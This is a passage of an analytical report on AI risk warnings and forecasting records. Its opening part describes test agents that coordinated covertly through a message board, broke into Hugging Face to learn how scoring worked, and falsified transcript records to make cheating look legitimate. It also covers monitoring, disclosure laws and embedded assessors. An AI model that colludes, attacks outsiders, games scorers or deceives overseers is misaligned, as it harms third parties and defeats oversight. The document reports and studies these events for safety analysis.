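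In July the staff treated the problem mainly as a security fault. They closed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the damaged system and resumed testing. They did this competently, but it didn't explain why agents that were supposed to work separately had started cooperating. The repairs happened to erase the message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another one. If someone responsible for the models' behaviour had also been in charge, they might have asked whether the agents would try again.

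Automated monitoring could also have brought the evidence together. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

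OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof to staff who want to continue. After the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule applied on 27 June, and had OpenAI placed that alert in this category, staff would have had to stop the test, because their own investigation had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule suits decisions where pausing causes little disruption. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training for much longer and kept its largest planned run on hold, so a short pause in June would almost certainly have disrupted even the company's own work less.

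The explanation of why staff missed the early signals rests mainly on OpenAI's own account, which outsiders have not checked. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's account is more believable where it admits serious mistakes, but it doesn't establish who knew what in May.

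### Whether an event during a test counts as arrival

The break-in counts as the risk's arrival because it harmed Hugging Face, which was outside OpenAI's test and had not agreed to take part. Agents reached private data and credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident implied that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

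The evidence is unusually good. Hugging Face detected the attack before anyone told it to look for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI then found stolen credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This kind of match between a victim's records and a developer's is listed in the earlier indicator table as close to proof. On the grading scale for first cases, the claim that AI attacked a third party no person had chosen would be "succeeded, grade 4".

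Claims about how often an ordinary customer's agent would attack surrounding systems don't get the same grade, because the incident is weak evidence for them. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have, and it gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, the usual ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100.

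The conditions in this case were still realistic, because AI companies regularly run their most capable models internally with fewer safeguards than customers get. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts also took the accidental attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, which is the kind of evidence the test was meant to produce safely.

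### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI made its role public a day after discovering it, though Booth reports that no law required the disclosure. By Booth's account, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that with such a high bar "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

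SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The test was designed to provoke hacking, not falsified records, so California could argue that the clause applied. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that a contained break-in doesn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

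The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it could not have applied to the incident. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored it, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of such an incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the narrower final text.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether the damage to Hugging Face qualifies is debatable. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act exempts models used only for research before they reach the market. An internal prototype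 did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, played a smaller part.

| Rules | Deadline after discovery | Report required in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Probably not, unless the deception clause applied |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, for GPT-5.6 Sol's part |

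None of these deadlines would have brought the public announcement forward, because each starts when the company discovers the incident. A duty to report hazards earlier, such as when an agent reaches the internet without permission, could have helped Hugging Face. On 27 June, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing, to a reader with no stake in finishing the test, what the agents had done and why the test could continue. Such a rule would generate many reports about trivial escapes, so it would need a regulator with enough staff to read them.

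### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outsiders working inside an AI company might notice a warning sign that its staff have come to see as normal. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published in September 2026, Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deception and benefits from this kind of access, but the facts support its argument. The agents sent their first message on 12 May, during training, and the model that drove the attack was never intended for release.

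Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside researchers "employee level" access too. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees,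 but he also welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

The assessors' usefulness will depend on what they can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests of its models' behaviour. Assessors with that assignment could find a badly designed test but might never see the security alerts that mattered in June. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader assignment, in which six people will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work, which would let readers tell whether a report of no problems covers the systems they care about.

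METR's investigation shows both the value and the weakness of the arrangement. OpenAI first said that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. METR's outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reached the more worrying conclusion that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

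METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Any assessor who finds a problem also needs someone with the authority to stop the work.

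### The October dismissals

Assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees could do so. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three published a letter on 8 October denying they had mishandled sensitive information.

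OpenAI said the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the three had breached trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent its staff an internal memo.

The researchers give a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's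 near-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, and it may have legitimate reasons to keep some of that private. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation.

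The three also warned that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Employees could be afraid even if the dismissals were justified, because they know only that people who talked to an assessor lost their jobs. Under the 5% threshold, an employee who thinks there is a 30% chance that a strange log indicates a serious problem should report it. But the employee risks being dismissed, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, so their personal threshold may be far above 30%.

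OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors has a section on discussions with employees. If employees had clear written permission to show assessors specified kinds of records, they would take less personal risk in raising a concern. An employee who saw an agent access the internet without authorization could then show an assessor the log the same day.

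## Testing the methods against past AI risk claims

An employee who shows an assessor a strange log still has to persuade someone to take it seriously. How seriously to take it depends partly on how earlier warnings turned out, and some AI risk claims are now old enough to check.

### Scoring a record fairly

Anyone can make a group of forecasters look good or bad by choosing which of their forecasts to quote. A fair scorer therefore grades every forecast on a list published before the outcomes occurred.

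The scorer should also settle a claim's wording before looking at what happened. Suppose an old claim was that AI would "transform" phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. A scorer who already knows that criminals use chatbots to write emails will be tempted to decide that the claim meant this. Writing down the five details of a checkable claim first helps prevent this. If the original text doesn't supply enough of these details, the scorer should grade the claim "too vague".

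The scorer also has to look for harms that occurred but weren't on the list. Suppose ten of a list's 20 claims came true, and 40 harms occurred in total over the same period. Half the claims were right, but the list included only a quarter of the harms.

Official records can be slow to show that a new type of crime has begun. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* points out that an act must be widely known and common before the law makes it a crime. Police statistics can also lag. The FBI's first separate count of AI-related complaints covered 2025, six years after the first probable voice-cloning theft.

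### Two early lists of AI misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes 19 ways people might use AI to do harm. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its claims have a deadline of February 2023. The paper presents the scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, so a scenario that never happened counts against it less than a failed prediction would.

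*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) identified no publicly documented AI-based attack, but warned that such attacks might be hard to distinguish from human work or simple automation. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, however, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Nobody can say with confidence whether that forecast was right, because an attack that used AI may have looked like any other.

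The second list came from a workshop that University College London held in February 2019, with results published in 2020. Its 31 participants came from universities, businesses, the police and government. In small groups, they rated about 20 AI-enabled crimes on harm, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers added the first two ratings, did the same with the last two, and used the lower total. A crime therefore ranked high only if it was both damaging and likely to succeed. Audio and video impersonation came first. The participants looked up to 15 years ahead, so their claims could still come true as late as 2034.

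The table grades ten of the main claims from the two lists. "Late" refers to the 2018 deadline, and "not arrived" means no well-documented public case fits the claim.

| Claim | List | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals will impersonate people with synthetic voices | Both | Arrived | Probable theft from a British energy company in March 2019 |
| Attackers will pose as other people on video calls | Both | Arrived late | The Arup theft in early 2024 |
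| AI will find software flaws and write code to exploit them | 2018 | Arrived late | Amazon's university case in September 2026 |
| AI will do much of the work of hacking | Both | Arrived late | The espionage campaign of 2025 |
| Fake recordings of politicians will mislead the public | Both | Smaller than feared | AI ads routine in US campaigns by 2026, but no proven effect on a result |
| AI will produce propaganda in bulk | Both | Smaller than feared | In use by May 2024, mostly with small audiences |
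| One person will attack with many autonomous drones | 2018 | Not arrived | The Kargu-2 case is unresolved and involved a government's forces |
| Terrorists will use driverless vehicles as weapons | Both | Not arrived | No documented attack |
| Attacks will become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace | 2018 | Too vague | No measure or threshold |
| Automated surveillance will help states suppress dissent | 2018 | Too vague | No level at which the claim becomes true |

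Six of the eight gradable claims had come true in some form by late 2026. The table leaves out many less prominent claims from the two lists, so this is not the lists' overall hit rate. One of the 2018 scenarios, for example, was that criminals would use AI to bargain with ransomware victims. Grading it would require records of those negotiations, which victims rarely publish. Harms that happened and attracted attention are easier to grade, so a selection like this one overstates the forecasters' accuracy.

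The digital claims were much more accurate than the physical ones. A criminal can copy software for almost nothing, but a drone attack requires hardware, explosives and a willingness to kill. Brundage and colleagues noted that much of robotics was progressing more slowly than other areas of AI, but they still expected physical attacks to outpace defences in the near term.

### What the two lists overlooked

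In late 2017, Reddit users were making pornographic videos with face-swapping software. Brundage and colleagues discussed the videos mainly as an early sign that people might stop trusting video evidence, and paid little attention to the people whose faces were in them. Fake intimate images are now one of the better-measured AI harms, affecting 2.2% of respondents in the ten-country survey.

The London workshop had no separate category for such images. Its participants tended to give low ratings to crimes that severely harmed one person at a time, and placed AI-assisted stalking near the bottom because they thought it couldn't operate at scale. This was a mistake in the method as much as in the forecast, because a crime with a single victim can still become widespread if thousands of people can commit it.

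Neither list included chatbots that reinforce delusions or AI agents that attack outsiders without anyone choosing the target. Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded accidents and mass unemployment, so these omissions don't show poor judgement. But a government that used their report as its only list of dangers would have been unprepared for the dangers it omitted.

The workshop's ratings also depended on that week's news. AI-written fake news was among the six crimes of greatest concern, partly because a newspaper story about the language model GPT-2 broke during the workshop and made the crime seem achievable.

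### The GPT-2 warning

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the model learned to predict the next word by training on 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue the text for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

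OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and released a much smaller version.

According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, academics who worked on language reacted largely negatively to the decision to withhold GPT-2. Some thought the model was nothing special, and some suspected that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. OpenAI's position was milder than the headlines. Its policy director, Jack Clark, said it was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that two or three more years of progress might change that, according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*.

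OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each size before the next came out.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could write convincing text |
| May | 355 million | Many others could probably train a model this good |
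| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse |

Outside researchers studied GPT-2 during the pauses. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the study tested the model with human help. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

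In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, readers found machine-written stories credible, but the stories didn't change their attitudes to immigration. By the end of 2019, there was good evidence that GPT-2 could produce plausible propaganda, but much less that it would manipulate people.

By November, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest scored 6.72. OpenAI considered the difference small, which made it more willing to release the full model. It also released a program that detected about 95% of the largest version's text. In August, OpenAI had written that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, so nobody could rely on this one to find misuse across the internet.

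### What OpenAI's monitoring could see

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes two ways OpenAI looked for misuse. To track criminals with low or moderate skill, staff watched forums and chat groups where people discussed disinformation, malware and fraud. State-sponsored groups rarely discuss their work in the open, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about them.

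Staff found plenty of discussion about misusing language models after GPT-2's release in spring 2019, but they later found fewer people experimenting with such misuse and no successful deployments. Analysts saw no change in state-sponsored operations.

Talk on the forums rose and fell with press coverage of language models. This makes it a poor indicator of approaching attacks, because people would probably have talked about GPT-2 after so many alarming headlines whether or not they could use it. A company that treated the talk as a warning would have raised a false alarm that its own announcement had helped to cause.

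The absence of successful misuse is somewhat better evidence, but a spammer who used GPT-2 and never mentioned it on a forum would have escaped notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

### What happened after GPT-2

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers from June 2020, so it could observe how customers used the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. Their purposes ranged much more widely than political disinformation and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, neither of which had featured prominently in the company's risk assessments.

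OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output as an early safeguard against propaganda, because past influence campaigns had involved long, misleading articles. In a trial, the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material could be the greater risk.

The evidence on capability grew stronger over the same period. Researchers at Georgetown University spent six months using GPT-3 to write false stories, slanted news and tweets. WIRED's *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now—and Dupe Human Readers* reports that GPT-3 might not match the best Russian propagandists but could amplify some deceptions that would be hard to spot. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports an experiment in which propaganda written by GPT-3 persuaded American readers.

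Proof that real campaigns were using AI came later. By May 2024, OpenAI had exposed several campaigns that used its models, though none had reached a large audience. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian-linked website that had begun using generative AI, and found that the site then published more, on a wider range of subjects, without becoming less persuasive. This is good evidence that AI helped a real propagandist produce material, which laboratory studies couldn't show.

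Getting people to read the material remained difficult. CyberScoop says AI sharply increased the volume of state propaganda, but notes that large platforms had become better at catching it. Lower production costs could matter even if each campaign reaches few people. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator says that cheaper production allows many more firms to sell influence campaigns.

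### Whether the warning was a false alarm

The 2019 warning can be read as three separate claims. The claim that people would soon misuse GPT-2 itself on a large scale was probably a false alarm. The claim that propagandists would use language models was right, although the first well-documented campaigns came about five years later. The claim that machine-written text would badly damage public debate is so far unproven, and the campaigns' small audiences count against it.

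Clark later compared AI forecasting to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison adds that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch by then cost only about $20.

In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, defended the decision to delay it when he criticised OpenAI's 2025 post on safety. He argued that an immediate release would probably have been harmless in hindsight, but that this didn't make it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

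Brundage is right that a decision should be judged on the evidence available at the time. The delay lasted only nine months and was easy to reverse, so even a fairly small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. But it could prevent only part of the harm, since more than five groups had reproduced the model by August. The research done during the pauses was probably more valuable than withholding the model.

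### Two general forecasting records

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has one of the few public records of graded AI forecasts. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

The hit rate is 48% if partial successes count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit and 67% if they count as full hits. The forecasters grade their own predictions and acknowledge that readers should be suspicious of the partial grades. They publish a reason for every grade and never edit the original wording of a prediction, so others can check the grading.

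Many of the missed forecasts were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018 the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Counting the forecast as correct because of what happened later would make the record meaningless, because almost any plausible forecast can come true eventually.

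This record provides little evidence about risk claims. By July 2026, only three of the graded predictions were classed as safety predictions, and two of those were hits. With so few, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Most of the other predictions concerned products, research results, investments and government decisions. The forecasters also chose events that were unlikely to happen in a given year, so a 48% hit rate may reflect more skill than it suggests. They have no count of the important events they failed to predict.

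Muehlhauser (2016) looked much further back, to test the common view that AI researchers have always promised too much. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973 and was sometimes extreme. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match.

Other famous examples look weaker in their original context. Simon also wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many other errors.

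A 1972 survey gives a more representative picture. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50. The second group was right, though people rarely quote its forecast.

Muehlhauser's study gives good reason to return to the original text before grading a claim. It can't show how reliable AI warnings are, because most of the early forecasts it covers were about when machines would match people, not what harm they would do. A forecaster could predict human-level AI decades too early and still be right that a much simpler system will help criminals clone a voice.

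### Lead times in seven cases

The next table compares seven harms. "By" marks the latest possible date, because earlier cases may exist. For the first five, lead time runs from the publication of Brundage and colleagues' report.

| Harm | First usable claim | First demonstration | First verified case | Routine | First to notice | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | February 2018 | By February 2018 | March 2019 (probable); early 2024 (confirmed) | AI-related fraud as a whole, by 2025 | Victims | 13 months, or about 6 years |
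| Fake political recordings | February 2018 | By late 2017 | By January 2024 | US campaign ads, 2026 | Unclear | At most 5 years 11 months |
| AI-written propaganda | February 2018 | 2019 | By May 2024 | Not measured | Unclear | At most 6 years 3 months |
| Intrusions run mostly by AI | February 2018 | 2016, in a simple form | September 2025 | By September 2026, on Anthropic's account | Anthropic | 7 years 7 months |
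| Attacks using flaws that AI found | February 2018 | 2016, in a simple form | September 2026 | Not shown | Amazon | 8 years 7 months |
| Chatbots worsening delusions | August 2023 | By October 2025 | By May 2024 | Not established | A psychiatrist, then patients' relatives | At most 9 months |
| AI attacks on targets nobody chose | By February 2026 | By February 2026, as separate behaviours | April 2026 | Not shown | Hugging Face, in July 2026 | At least 2 months |

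The 2016 demonstrations were part of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs attacked each other's systems without human help. The winner did poorly against human experts. If the lead times for hacking were measured instead from the first AI system that could threaten a well-defended company, they would be years shorter.

The table leaves out biological weapons, which have no confirmed case, and job losses, which have no identifiable first victim.

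Lead time was long for the harms people had listed and short for the two they hadn't. This is partly because the listed harms involved criminals or propagandists doing familiar things with a new tool, which is easier to imagine than the two late additions, in which products or agents behaved in ways their makers didn't intend.

People were unprepared despite a long lead time. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues described an attacker who might one day pose as someone else in a video chat. Six years later, that kind of call deceived the Arup employee. The warning was specific enough for a company to require a second check on large payments, but it had no reliable date and was one of 19 scenarios, so a manager had little reason to act on it before the others.

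### Which methods would have helped

Expert lists gave the earliest warning of the first five harms but no indication of when to act. They also included drone and driverless-car attacks that have not happened. Acting on every scenario at once would have been expensive, though simple precautions such as calling back before paying would have been worthwhile.

Capability tests could have narrowed estimates of when AI hacking would begin, since scores rose before AI began to run real intrusions. They could also have revealed the danger to delusional users, if anyone had written a suitable test. But treating a worrying test result as a sign of imminent harm would have raised a false alarm over GPT-2, and would have led people to expect more harm after the 2025 virology results than anyone has yet observed.

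Usage records were the best source for detecting the espionage campaign, because Anthropic could see how the model was being used, while the victims could see only an intrusion. The records would have been little help to the British energy company, whose executive only heard a voice on the phone. They were also no help in detecting the April 2026 intrusions until someone searched them.

Hospital records could have revealed the harm to patients with delusions before the press reported it. Only a systematic count could show that AI political ads had become routine.

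News reports were the main source of outright false alarms. They spread the story of a drone that killed its operator, the claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, and the claim that criminals had released PromptLock. Asking the six questions for checking a first case would have exposed all three, because the drone story involved no real test, the 80% figure had no sound method behind it, and PromptLock had no victim.

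Requiring two kinds of evidence before warning of a risk, such as a strong test result and confirmed misuse, would have avoided the false alarm over GPT-2. But it would have given no lead time for AI-run intrusions, because the first confirmed misuse was the harm itself. A better compromise is to respond to test results with precautions that take little effort, and to say that a risk has arrived only when there are confirmed cases.

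### How far to trust the comparison

Seven cases are too few to rank the methods. Even if one method had caught all seven, its true success rate could be as low as 65%, by the same kind of calculation as the rule of three. That figure assumes the cases are independent and representative, which they aren't. Five of the first claims come from a single report, and all seven harms are included because they happened and somebody documented them.

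The largest gap in these tests is that they omit forgotten warnings, which probably include many 2018 predictions of AI harms that never happened. Leaving them out makes experts look more accurate and hides the false alarms the methods would have raised. Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators improved several methods after studying these same cases. OpenAI's estimate that its new monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack has this weakness.

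A better test would start before the outcomes are known. A group could publish a set of risk claims with all five details, ask outsiders to grade them, and keep a running list of harms that nobody predicted. The graders would need about 50 claims to distinguish a method that is right 70% of the time from one that is right half the time. Writing that many would take five years at the State of AI Report's pace of ten claims a year.
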